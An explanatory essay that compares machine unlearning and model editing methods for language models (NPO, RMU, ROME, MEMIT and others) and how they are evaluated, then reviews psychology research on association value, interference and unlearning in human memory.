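# Whether densely associated concepts are harder to unlearn or edit in language models

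## How language models hold facts, and how unlearning and editing change them

The fact that Paris is the capital of France appears many thousands of times in a large language model's training text, while an obscure person's birthplace may appear only once. Is the fact about Paris harder to remove from the trained model, or to replace with a different answer, than the birthplace?

The field of machine unlearning studies how to remove knowledge from a trained model, usually for privacy, copyright or safety. The field of model editing studies how to replace one answer with another, for instance after a country has moved its capital. Developers could do either by correcting the training text and retraining from the start, but that costs too much to do for every request, so both fields look for a less expensive way to change a finished model. Psychology gives some reason to think that a fact's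 links to other material matter here, since people learn something faster when it already calls up many associations. Models may not behave the same way, and even if they do, old facts may not be harder to remove. How easily a model learns a new fact, how completely it loses the old answer and how much else the change damages can vary independently.

### Facts as probabilities

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. During pretraining, the first stage of training, an optimisation program goes through a huge collection of text and adjusts the weights slightly at each position to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns facts through these adjustments, rather than having them entered one at a time.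 For example, "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" so often that weights which make it probable there reduce errors over the whole collection.

Researchers write a fact of this kind as a triple of subject, relation and answer, here (France, capital, Paris). Most papers call the third item the object. Models are trained on sentences rather than triples, so testing whether a model has a triple requires turning it back into words. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) found that facts that are frequent in the training text are harder to unlearn. To test whether a model knew capitals, for example, they put country names into the template "What is the capital of {country}?" and looked at how the model continued. A model may answer one wording correctly and another incorrectly, which causes much of the difficulty in measuring whether a fact has been removed.

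### Unlearning

Unlearning methods start from two sets of examples. The forget set holds the content to remove, and the retain set protects everything else. Most methods then continue training with an objective of this form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\ell_{\text{forget}}(y\mid x;\theta)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\ell_{\text{retain}}(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

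Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. The retain loss is usually the ordinary prediction loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability of $y$ given $x$. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

The simplest forget loss, used in gradient ascent, is $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the prediction loss with its sign reversed. Each step makes "Paris" less probable after the prompt, where pretraining had made it more probable. This loss has no lower bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show for a simple classifier that the updates don't shrink even after the classifier has stopped giving the answer. In language models, the weights keep changing until the output is gibberish, which they call catastrophic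 collapse. Adding the retain loss, a combination called GradDiff, limits the damage but requires balancing two opposing losses. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, still describe that balance as fragile.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps only the worse answer, and the content of the forget set plays that part:

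$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the one used in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. With $\beta=1$, the weight is about 0.18 when the answer's probability is a tenth of its original value.

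That weight depends on the original model's confidence in the answer, so NPO eases off sooner on the facts that the model was most confident about. Suppose (with $\beta=1$ again) that two answers both have a probability of 5% partway through unlearning, one down from 90% and the other from 10%. The weight is about 0.11 for the first and 0.67 for the second. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *Simplicity Prevails* and proposed SimNPO, which drops the original model from the formula and divides the log-probability of the answer by its length in tokens. In experiments that use NPO, then, some of the resistance of well-known facts could come from the loss function rather than the facts themselves.

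Fan and colleagues compared three unlearning losses on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They used each loss to remove 5% of these authors from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, then tested statistically whether the result differed from a model trained without them. A higher p-value means less evidence of a difference, and it was 0.99 for SimNPO, 0.79 for NPO and about two in a billion for gradient ascent. The score for general usefulness fell from 0.62 to 0.58 with SimNPO, 0.57 with NPO and zero with gradient ascent.

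Refusal training instead teaches the model to answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set. The loss does not directly penalize the old answer. In the TOFU comparison, refusal training kept usefulness at 0.57 but failed the statistical test as badly as gradient ascent did. The benchmark's truth ratio measures how probable wrong answers are relative to the right one, and refusal training moved it only about a third of the way from the original model's value to that of a model trained without the forget-set authors. This looks like suppression, because the model no longer gives the old answer to the tested question, but one can still show that the answer is present.

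Representation misdirection (RMU) leaves the output alone and works on the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer. In the form that *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|^2$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at one chosen layer, $u$ a random direction and $c$ a constant. Text from the forget set gets a hidden state that points nowhere useful, and retain text keeps the one it had. The loss looks at a single layer, but, as Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, describe the method, the updates go to that layer and the two before it.

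*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which covers hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, introduced RMU. The first version of the method had a different name and steered the hidden states along the difference between a prompt that calls the model a novice and one that calls it an expert. On Zephyr-7B, an open model, it reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

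### Editing

Editing methods mostly try to make narrower changes, which requires some idea of where a fact is stored. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where facts are stored in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and is small by present standards. Each of its layers has an attention component, which carries information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The researchers ran the model on 1,000 factual statements, ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, and then ran it with the noise but with one hidden state restored to its value from the first run.

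The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Putting back one state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. For the MLP's contribution alone the recovery peaked at 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention at the same token. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers work as a kind of lookup: a vector that stands for the subject comes in, a vector with properties of that subject goes out, and attention in higher layers carries the result to the end of the sentence. (Strictly, the experiment shows where a restored signal helps. That a fact is stored in the same place is a further step.)

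Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, puts this idea to work by changing one matrix $W$ in one MLP. It treats $W$ as a memory in which a key vector $k$ retrieves a value vector $Wk$. To make Lyon the capital of France, the method needs three things:

- The stored key, $k_*$, which represents France. ROME feeds in the name after 50 short random beginnings and averages the vectors that reach $W$ at the last token of the name.
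- The wanted value, $v_*$. An optimiser searches for a vector that, in place of the normal output of $W$, makes the model continue "The capital of France is" with "Lyon". A second term keeps the continuation of "France is a" close to what it was, so that France remains a country.
- The key covariance, $C=KK^\top$, a summary of the keys that $W$ ordinarily receives. The researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text.

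The new matrix then follows in closed form, without further training:

$$\hat W = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The change to the matrix is rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. The factor $C^{-1}$ turns the row vector away from directions that are common in keys from ordinary text, although the outputs for keys similar to $k_*$ still change somewhat. The formula has no term for the old answer, "Paris". ROME sets only what one matrix returns for one key, so the edit works only if that output outweighs whatever else in the network favours the old answer.

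Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false facts they built so that the new answer starts out improbable. Across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in nearly every case on the edited wording and in 96.4% of cases on paraphrases. On neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer was more probable than the edit's new answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning did just as well on the edited wording, but the correct answer was more probable in only 40.4% of cases on neighbouring subjects.

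A ROME edit is about the purest case of a single targeted update, because it changes the weights once to alter one fact in one form of wording. The edit also applies in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed from ROME, handles thousands of facts together. Its change to a layer is

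$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where $K_1$ stacks the keys of all the new facts, $R$ holds the gaps between the wanted values and what the old weights return, and $C_0$ is a scaled covariance of the old keys. ROME forces the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT accepts a best compromise in the least-squares sense between new and old facts, a contrast that *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) works out in detail.

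MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the needed shift in the hidden state, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, so the layers contribute roughly equal shares. After 10,000 MEMIT edits on a question-answering benchmark, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time when the question was paraphrased. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it gave the new answer 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

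In-context editing changes the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses the simplest version, which puts the new statement before the question. A more elaborate version, IKE, adds three kinds of demonstrations, which *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as copy, update and retain. For the French example, a copy demonstration would repeat that the capital of France is Lyon, an update demonstration would rephrase that statement, and a retain demonstration would keep Madrid as the capital of Spain.

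Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, compared IKE with ROME and MEMIT on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. All three gave the new answer to the direct prompt more than 99% of the time. When the prompt was reworded, IKE stayed at 98.0%, while ROME dropped to 74.7% and MEMIT to 78.2%. But when a prompt cast doubt on the new fact, IKE fell to 1.3%, and the model went back to the old answer in about half the cases. ROME and MEMIT also fell, to 16.9% and 24.2%. IKE's reversion is easy to understand, since IKE leaves the old fact in the weights.

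### How researchers check the result

The table shows how each type of test applies to an edit that changes France's capital from Paris to Lyon, and to an attempt to make the model unlearn the capital.

| Test | Example | Wanted after editing | Wanted after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "What is the capital of France?" | Lyon | No better than a guess |
| Paraphrase | "France's capital city is called" | Lyon | No better than a guess |
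| Related facts | "Which river runs through the capital of France?" | The Rhône | No route back to Paris |
| Unrelated facts | "What is the capital of Spain?" | Madrid, as before | Madrid, as before |
| Comparison with a model never trained on the material | The same questions, put to both models | Seldom used | The same behaviour |

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls the first four reliability, generalization, portability and locality, and other editing papers use similar names. But the standard for success varies a good deal between papers, even under the same name. CounterFact counts an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both, while Ren and colleagues require the new answer to be the most probable of all. Results also depend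 on which unrelated facts are tested. Meng and colleagues found that testing randomly drawn facts detects damage poorly, because edits tend to damage facts about neighbouring subjects, so CounterFact tests those instead.

A wrong answer to a direct question is weak evidence that a model has unlearned a fact. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared framework for testing unlearning methods, cite work in which rewording the question raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. Lee and colleagues copy hidden states from the unlearned model into the original one, layer by layer, and test whether the original can still produce the answer from them. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in a model that never had it. This score distinguished models with the knowledge from models without it at 0.971, where 0.5 is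 chance and 1 is perfect separation, compared with 0.722 for a common measure of how far the model's answer overlaps with the correct text.

Comparison with a model that was never trained on the facts in question is the most demanding test, but it is also the hardest to run for densely associated facts. It works on TOFU because the model learns about TOFU's invented authors only in a short extra round of training. Wybitul and colleagues ran a version of it for real knowledge by training a model of 254 million weights on Wikipedia without the biology articles. Nobody is likely to train a large model on text stripped of every trace that Paris is the capital of France, so researchers mostly have to use weaker tests for the most densely associated facts.

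### What is still in use in 2026

Most of these methods date from 2022 to 2024, and some are now more dated than others. The unlearning methods are still standard. *TULIP*, which introduced a new method in September 2026, uses GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU as baselines. That same month, Wybitul and colleagues included RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent among their three standard algorithms. When Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods in 2025, SimNPO came first, though they had reservations about the ranking procedure.

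Editing methods have changed more, largely because researchers now care about making many edits in sequence. ROME is still among the baselines in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), along with MEMIT and the newer AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit keeps the locate-and-change approach of ROME and MEMIT but confines each change to directions that leave existing knowledge nearly untouched, called the null space. It does much better over a long series of edits. In the tests of *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), MEMIT never scored above 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1, while AlphaEdit scored between 0.08 and 0.99 depending on the measure. These scores are limited evidence against older results on which facts are hard to edit, at least where the researchers made one edit per run, as Ma and colleagues did.

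In-context editing is also still being developed. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on IKE, though retrieval, a close relative of IKE, may be the better practical choice. Ren and colleagues tested a simple retrieval system that looks up the new fact in an external store and gives it to the model with the question. It beat every weight-editing method they tried under every condition, while the weight edits consistently damaged the model's core abilities. This is a strong argument for leaving the weights alone when the goal is only an up-to-date answer, but retrieval does not remove the old fact from the model.

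## Association value: why meaningful material is learned faster

Psychologists came to study how associations affect learning after an attempt to exclude them from experiments failed. In *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described experiments on himself with about 2,300 syllables, each a vowel sound between two consonants. He drew syllables at random, arranged them in series, and read each series aloud at a fixed pace until he could recite it without hesitation. He chose nonsense syllables to avoid the associations and varying interest of poetry and prose, so that series of the same length would be about equally hard to learn.

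In practice, some series of syllables took much more work to learn than others, and Ebbinghaus called the variations "almost incomprehensible". He attributed them to his native language, which made some combinations of letters easier for him than others. When he memorized a few cantos of Byron's *Don Juan*, his results varied no more widely than for series of syllables that took about as long to learn.

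### Measuring association value

Researchers should be able to measure how much a syllable calls to mind before anyone tries to learn it. Glaze (1928) seems to have made the first systematic attempt, according to Mickelson (1968), *Meaningfulness (m) in Children's Verbal Learning*, a thesis that reviews this work and adds four experiments. Glaze showed 2,019 syllables to 15 college students and asked what each one meant to them. A syllable's association value was the percentage of students who had an association to it.

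Glaze's measure cannot distinguish a syllable that gives everyone one faint idea from a syllable that gives everyone ten. Noble (1952) dealt with this by counting associations. He gave airmen 96 two-syllable items, about a fifth of them invented and the rest English words, and had them write down as many different associated words as they could in 60 seconds for each item. The score, which he called $m$ for meaningfulness, is the average number of words per person:

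$$m=\frac{\sum R}{N}$$

Here $R$ is the number of words that one person wrote and $N$ is the number of people. Scores ran from 0.99 to 9.61, with invented words such as GOJEY near the bottom and familiar words such as KITCHEN near the top. When Noble and Parker (1960) repeated the procedure with college students, the new scores correlated at 0.97 with those from the airmen, so $m$ is a stable property of an item, at least among American adults of that period.

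Other researchers asked people to rate items. In their book *Meaningfulness and Verbal Learning* (1960), Underwood and Schulz compared Noble's scores with ratings of the same items. Hotar (1966), in *Generalization of the Paired-Associate Model to Definition Learning*, gives the correlations as 0.90 for ease of learning, 0.92 for familiarity and 0.78 for ease of pronunciation. This agreement suggests the measurements are sound, but it makes the effect harder to explain, because an item with many associations is usually also familiar and easy to say, and any of these properties could be what helps the learner.

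### How much faster people learn

Researchers used these scores mostly to predict performance on two tasks. In serial learning, people learn a list in a fixed order. In paired-associate learning, they study pairs of items, then see the first item of each pair (the stimulus) and must produce the second (the response). People need fewer trials on both tasks when the items have a high association value. Hinck (1958), in *The Effect of Association Value of Nonsense Syllables*, cites Guilford's finding that people learn three-letter words in about a third of the trials they need for the same number of nonsense syllables.

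But words differ from nonsense syllables in many ways, so Mickelson's experiments, which used only common nouns, are more informative. She had 135 nine-year-olds write down associations to 120 nouns, which gave scores from 8.41 for "house" to 0.41 for "possession". She then made lists of high-scoring and low-scoring nouns, closely matched for length, first letter and frequency in print, and gave the lists to other children of the same age.

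| Task | Measure | High association value | Low association value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven pairs of nouns | Average trials to one perfect performance | 3.54 | 7.00 |
| Nine nouns in a fixed order | Average trials to one perfect performance | 5.08 | 8.00 |
| Fourteen nouns in any order | Average nouns recalled after three minutes' study | 7.09 | 3.81 |

Matching for frequency is important because common words tend to have more associations. In the paired task, the low-scoring nouns were slightly more common in print than the high-scoring ones (an average count of 559 against 501 in about 4.5 million words). Children still needed about twice as many trials to learn the low-scoring nouns, so association value isn't just a measure of frequency.

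### Whether the stimulus or the response matters more

Stoddard (1929) had one group of American pupils learn to give the English word for a French one, and another group learn the reverse. Pupils who answered in English averaged 15.1 out of 25, while those who answered in French averaged 8.0. English words presumably had far more associations for these pupils, which suggests that association value helps more in the response than in the stimulus.

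Cieutat, Stockwell and Noble (1958) tested this more carefully with Noble's own items, in lists that covered all four combinations of high and low association value. The lists were easiest when both stimulus and response had high values, and hardest when both had low values. Of the two mixed lists, the one with low-value stimuli and high-value responses was easier to learn. But the stimulus mattered too, especially when the response had few associations. Many later experiments found the same order, and Hotar concludes from them that the response's effect is slightly to several times larger than the stimulus's.

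Underwood and Schulz explained the difference by dividing the task into two stages. The learner first learns to produce the response, then connects it to the right stimulus. Someone who must answer GOJEY has to learn the word itself first, while someone who must answer KITCHEN already knows the word and can go almost straight to the second stage. On this theory, the association value of the response mainly affects the first stage, and the association value of the stimulus mainly affects the second.

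So the response should lose its special importance if learners don't have to recall it. Hairfield (1965), in *Meaningfulness in the "Associative" Stage of Paired-Associate Learning*, tested this with 72 students by making the correct responses available whenever a stimulus appeared. The effect of association value then didn't differ significantly between stimulus and response. The theory predicts this, but with so few students the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The more useful result is probably that items with high association value were still easier to learn, so easier recall of the response can't be the whole explanation.

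### Why old associations might have got in the way

The stimulus results bear most directly on whether something that already has many associations takes on new ones more easily. Pairs with more meaningful stimuli were learned faster, but the opposite result was also plausible. Someone learning to answer "47" to "kitchen" might think of "stove", "food" or "table" instead. GOJEY has almost no such competing associations, so one might reasonably have expected it to be the better stimulus.

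Cieutat and colleagues found instead that, with low-value responses, people learned more easily when the stimulus had many associations than when it had few. So, at least for arbitrary new pairings like these, a stimulus that already has many meanings acquires another one more easily. But pairing "kitchen" with 47 doesn't contradict anything the learner knows about kitchens, whereas learning that the capital of France is now Lyon would require displacing an old answer.

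### What might explain the advantage

The simplest possible explanation is familiarity. In 1949 Underwood suggested that people learn meaningful material faster because they have encountered it more often. If he was right, extra exposure beforehand should make up for a low association value.

Ley and Locascio (1970), in *Effects of familiarization, associative reaction time, and meaningfulness of response terms*, gave 32 students 20 practice trials with a list of five-letter items. Half practised the eight items they would later learn as responses to two-digit numbers, and the other half practised unrelated items. Practising the response items sped up learning when their association value was low but not when it was high, as one would expect if high-value items are already familiar enough. When the five-letter items were the stimuli instead, practice had no effect, but a high association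 value still helped. Familiarity therefore seems to explain part of the advantage of high-value items as responses, but little of their advantage as stimuli.

Other experiments on familiarity have had inconsistent results. In one that Hotar describes, by Kanungo, Lambert and Mauer (1962), people who repeated common words many times before learning them as responses did worse than people who hadn't repeated them. The researchers argued that heavy repetition temporarily makes a word less meaningful. If so, more exposure can lower a word's association value.

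Underwood and Schulz emphasised pronunciation, and Goss (1963) emphasised speed of recognition. Both ideas are close to familiarity, because the sooner a learner can say or recognise an item, the sooner it can serve as a stimulus. They make sense for nonsense syllables but explain much less about ordinary words. "Wool" and "wine" are about equally easy to say, but "wool" scored 4.85 with Mickelson's nine-year-olds and "wine" only 2.07.

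The explanation most relevant to densely associated material is that existing associations link the two items in a pair. A learner pairing "chicken" with "hospital" might think of chicken soup and then of illness, whereas GOJEY provides no such link. If learning speed depends on the number of these links, $m$ should predict learning among familiar words too, even when their other properties are held constant.

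Smythe and Paivio (1968), in *A comparison of the effectiveness of word imagery and meaningfulness*, separated the effect of $m$, the number of verbal associations a word evokes, from that of imagery, how readily it evokes a mental picture. They built lists of twelve pairs from 40 nouns, varying the two separately, and eighty students each learned one list. Nouns that evoked pictures easily were easier to learn, particularly as stimuli. A higher $m$ gave no benefit for stimuli or responses, and nouns with lower $m$ were slightly easier to learn as responses. Imagery and $m$ correlated at 0.72 across a larger set of 925 nouns, so imagery may explain some of the effects that earlier researchers attributed to verbal associations.

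Mickelson's results are open to the same objection. She balanced her lists for concreteness, but she classed "committee", "possession" and "nation" as concrete nouns along with "chicken" and "farm". Part of the gap she found could come from differences in how easily children can picture the words.

On the other hand, Smythe and Paivio's low-value nouns still had an average $m$ of 4.80, far above Noble's lowest item at 0.99. Their result is good evidence about differences among ordinary nouns and says little about the difference between an ordinary noun and a near-meaningless item. A reasonable reading is that the first few associations help a lot and that further ones help much less. (None of these experiments tested that directly.)

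### Whether an item can borrow associations

Silverstein and Dienstbier (1968), in *Can the superior learnability of meaningful and pleasant words be transferred to nonsense syllables?*, tested whether a nonsense syllable becomes easier to learn once it is linked to a word with many associations. They ran two experiments, one with 48 women and one with 32 men. Students first learned to respond to nonsense syllables with words, some with high $m$ and some with low. They then learned to respond to numbers with the same syllables.

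The students learned the high-$m$ words faster, as usual. But they didn't learn the syllables that had been paired with those words any faster than the other syllables, or rate them as more meaningful. One plausible reason is that each syllable had gained only one association, whichever word it was paired with. The syllables served only as responses in the second list, so those paired with high-$m$ words might still have made better stimuli.

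In a second condition the words differed in pleasantness. In the men's experiment, syllables paired with pleasant words received higher pleasantness ratings, but the men learned them no faster. *Meaning Established by Classical Conditioning* suggests how this kind of transfer could work. If a syllable appears with "pretty" on one trial, "sweet" on another and "healthy" on a third, the reader may attach the shared positive feeling to it without forming a stable link to any one word. A feeling can apparently pass to a new item without the associations that make a word easy to learn.

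More recent work on equivalence classes is more favourable to the idea that associations help learning. People first learn a few links among unrelated items, such as A with B and B with C. The items form an equivalence class if people then treat them all as interchangeable, for example by choosing A when they see C, without being taught that link. People form such classes more often when one item is a meaningful picture and the rest are abstract shapes, so one item's associations can help people learn a whole set.

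How much the picture helps depends on its position. Nartey, Arntzen and Fields (2015) taught people chains of five items, one link at a time. People formed classes most often when the picture was first or third in the chain and less often when it was second or fourth. When it was last, they did about as badly as people in other experiments who had only abstract shapes. Teaching all the links together sharply reduced success, wherever the picture was.

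Existing associations can also hinder people in these experiments. Several researchers, including Watt, Keenan, Barnes and Cairns (1991), used items that already had conflicting associations for the participants, such as Catholic and Protestant names in Northern Ireland during the Troubles. People were less likely to form classes that combined items from both sides of such a division. This interference appears when the new links conflict with the old ones. It was not found with "kitchen", where one might have expected it.

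### From word pairs to facts, and from learning to forgetting

Hotar tested material closer to facts than noun pairs are. He taught arithmetical definitions to 434 seventh-grade pupils, with the term as the stimulus and its definition as the response. He then checked in 15 comparisons whether the four combinations of high and low stimulus and response values came out in the order that either theory predicts. The order that gives more weight to the response appeared twice, as did the order that gives more weight to the stimulus. When he counted only word-for-word answers, the response order appeared four times. The rule that responses matter more therefore seems fairly specific to short, arbitrary pairs.

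It is also unclear whether people remember meaningful material longer once they have learned it. Mickelson gave 128 children a list of nine high-value and nine low-value nouns, and tested separate groups immediately and after one, three and 24 hours. The children recalled more of the high-value nouns at every interval, but recall of the two kinds declined roughly in parallel. Ekstrand and Underwood (1965) made sure people had learned both kinds of material equally well at the start, and found no difference in how much they retained.

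Other results depend on how retention was tested. Underwood and Richardson (1956) found that association value affected how people relearned material after 24 hours but not how much they recalled. Dowling and Braun (1957) found an effect on recall but none on relearning. On this evidence, a high association value clearly speeds learning, but it may not slow forgetting once people have learned high- and low-association material equally well.

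All of these experiments measured how people acquire new associations or how long they keep them, not how old meanings are removed. A child who learned to answer one noun with another still knew what both nouns meant, and the experimenters did not try to remove those meanings.

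## Whether people can unlearn an old association

Psychologists came closest to removing an association by teaching people one response to an item and then a different response to the same item. Suppose a first list pairs the syllable ZIL with the adjective "gentle", and a second list pairs ZIL with "distant". Psychologists call this design A-B, A-C, where A is the stimulus, B the first response and C the second. After people have studied both lists, the experimenter shows them ZIL again and tests their memory for one or both adjectives.

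The design can measure two effects. Retroactive interference is the loss of "gentle" caused by learning "distant". To measure it, experimenters compare these people with others who learned the first list and then spent the same time on something irrelevant. Negative transfer is the extra difficulty of learning "distant" because ZIL already has a partner. Experimenters measure it against the difficulty of learning pairs in which both items are new. If one effect is large, the other isn't necessarily large.

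### Unlearning and competition

Someone who can no longer produce "gentle" may have lost its link to ZIL, which psychologists called unlearning. Or the link may be as strong as ever, but "distant" comes to mind first, which they called response competition. Delprato's 1968 thesis, *Short-Term Reductions in Retroactive Inhibition as a Function of Unreinforced Recall*, reviews the early work and traces the competition view to McGeoch, who argued in 1932 that the old link keeps its full strength.

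Melton and Irwin (1940) found that as people practised the second list more, they gave second-list responses by mistake more often and then much less often, while forgetting of the first list stayed high. If competition alone caused the forgetting, it should have been greatest when these mistakes were most common. Melton and Irwin tentatively suggested that unlearning explained the rest. But people might still have been thinking of the wrong word, recognising it as wrong and saying nothing. Underwood (1950) therefore gave people eight seconds to answer instead of the usual two, which should have been enough time to reject one word and find the other, but forgetting didn't decrease.

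Barnes and Underwood (1959) tested this more directly by asking people for both responses. People learned eight syllable-adjective pairs until they could get through the list once without a mistake. They then practised a second list, with the same syllables and new adjectives, for one, five, ten or twenty trials. Finally, they saw the eight syllables and had four minutes to write down both adjectives for each. Nobody had to choose between the two adjectives or answer quickly, so competition should have had little effect. The more people had practised the second list, the fewer first-list adjectives they could write down, and the extra time this practice took couldn't explain the loss. According to Delprato, most researchers accepted this result as the first conclusive evidence of unlearning.

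People lost access to the old adjectives, but a weaker link to the syllable is only one possible reason. McGovern (1964) pointed out that someone who learns "gentle" in an experiment connects it with the general setting as well as with the syllable ZIL. If the connection with the setting weakens, the word becomes harder to produce whatever the prompt. Her results largely supported this idea. People lost first-list responses even when the second list shared no stimuli or responses with the first. But when she gave some people all the old syllables and adjectives and asked them only to match the two, having learned new adjectives for the same syllables (the A-B, A-C design) still impaired their matching. So people seem to lose some of the specific link and some access to the whole first list.

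People can also learn the new response without losing the old one. Knight (1974), in *Meaningfulness and Degree of First-List Learning as Related to Transfer*, describes an experiment in which Jung (1970) kept switching people between the two lists. Reusing the old stimuli made the second list much harder, with an average of 10.2 correct responses against 24.7 for people whose second list was entirely new. On the list both groups shared, the scores were close (33.5 and 36.0) and didn't differ significantly. People still remembered the old responses despite the large negative transfer, apparently because they kept using them.

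Delprato's own experiment gives another reason to doubt that the old responses had been lost. People learned two lists and then tried repeatedly to recall the first, without being told whether they were right. On a later written test, they recalled more of the first list than people who had spent the same seven minutes on an unrelated task. People who had learned only one list got no such benefit from trying to recall it. The participants had not been shown the old adjectives again, so at least some of the "unlearned" responses must still have been in memory.

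### Whether the old response comes back

The most common explanation of unlearning in the 1960s compared it with extinction in animals. A dog that has learned to expect food after a bell stops responding if the food stops coming. Similarly, a person learning the second list might keep thinking of "gentle", find that it is now wrong, and gradually stop thinking of it. If this explanation were right, people who gave more of the old responses by mistake should have unlearned more. But when experimenters encouraged guessing during the second list, people made more of these mistakes and still unlearned about the same amount.

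Extinguished responses often return after a rest, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery, so "gentle" should return too. The evidence was divided. Among the A-B, A-C experiments that Delprato lists, five found that people recalled more of the first list after a delay of 16 minutes to 48 hours than they had at first. One of the five found this only when people slept during the delay. Two more experiments found a weaker effect, in which recall of the first list declined, but less than it did for people who had learned only one list. Another five found no clear sign of either effect. Delprato concludes that something like spontaneous recovery may occur, but under conditions that nobody had yet identified.

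Recovery is easier to understand if the old link was never weakened much. *A Model for Interference and Forgetting* describes one way this could work. In the model, the context in which someone learned a pair helps bring it to mind later. Just after the second list, a person's surroundings and state of mind are still close to those in which they learned "distant", which favours that answer. As the context changes over time, "distant" loses some of this advantage. On this account, "gentle" can become harder to recall, and then easier again, while its link with ZIL stays the same.

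Wixted (2004) writes that the older theory, based on unlearning, spontaneous recovery and response competition, at first offered a compelling explanation of how earlier learning interferes with later memory, but failed more than thirty years earlier as contrary evidence accumulated. The experimental results still stand, though "unlearning" is best read as a name for the loss on a test like Barnes and Underwood's, without assuming a cause.

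Recall tests do not easily detect an old association that no longer produces an answer. *Unlearning a stimulus–response association* (2006) used reaction times instead. Participants practised a fixed pairing of four stimuli with four responses, then switched to a different pairing of the same stimuli and responses. For example, a stimulus first paired with response 1 might now be paired with response 3. After responding to that stimulus, people were slow to give response 1 if the next trial required it. The stimulus probably still called up response 1, and holding it back made it briefly harder to produce. The slowing persisted even after extended practice with the new pairing. The experiment used simple responses rather than words, but it is good evidence that an old association can remain active in someone who reliably gives the new answer, which language model researchers would call suppression.

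### Whether meaningful stimuli are harder to re-pair

None of this yet distinguishes stimuli with many associations from those with few. People learn a first arbitrary partner more easily for a meaningful stimulus than for a meaningless one, but the same might not be true of a second partner.

Martin (1968) argued that people should find it easier to learn a new response to a meaningless stimulus than to a meaningful one, because they can perceive the meaningless one in more than one way. This is the encoding variability hypothesis, where "encoding" means the form in which a person registers the stimulus. Knight illustrates it with KUV and JOY. Someone learning to answer "chair" to KUV may notice only the UV. If they later have to answer "sky" instead, they can attend to KU, and the old link between UV and "chair" then causes little trouble. JOY is a word, and people take it in whole every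 time, so the old answer comes up whenever they see it.

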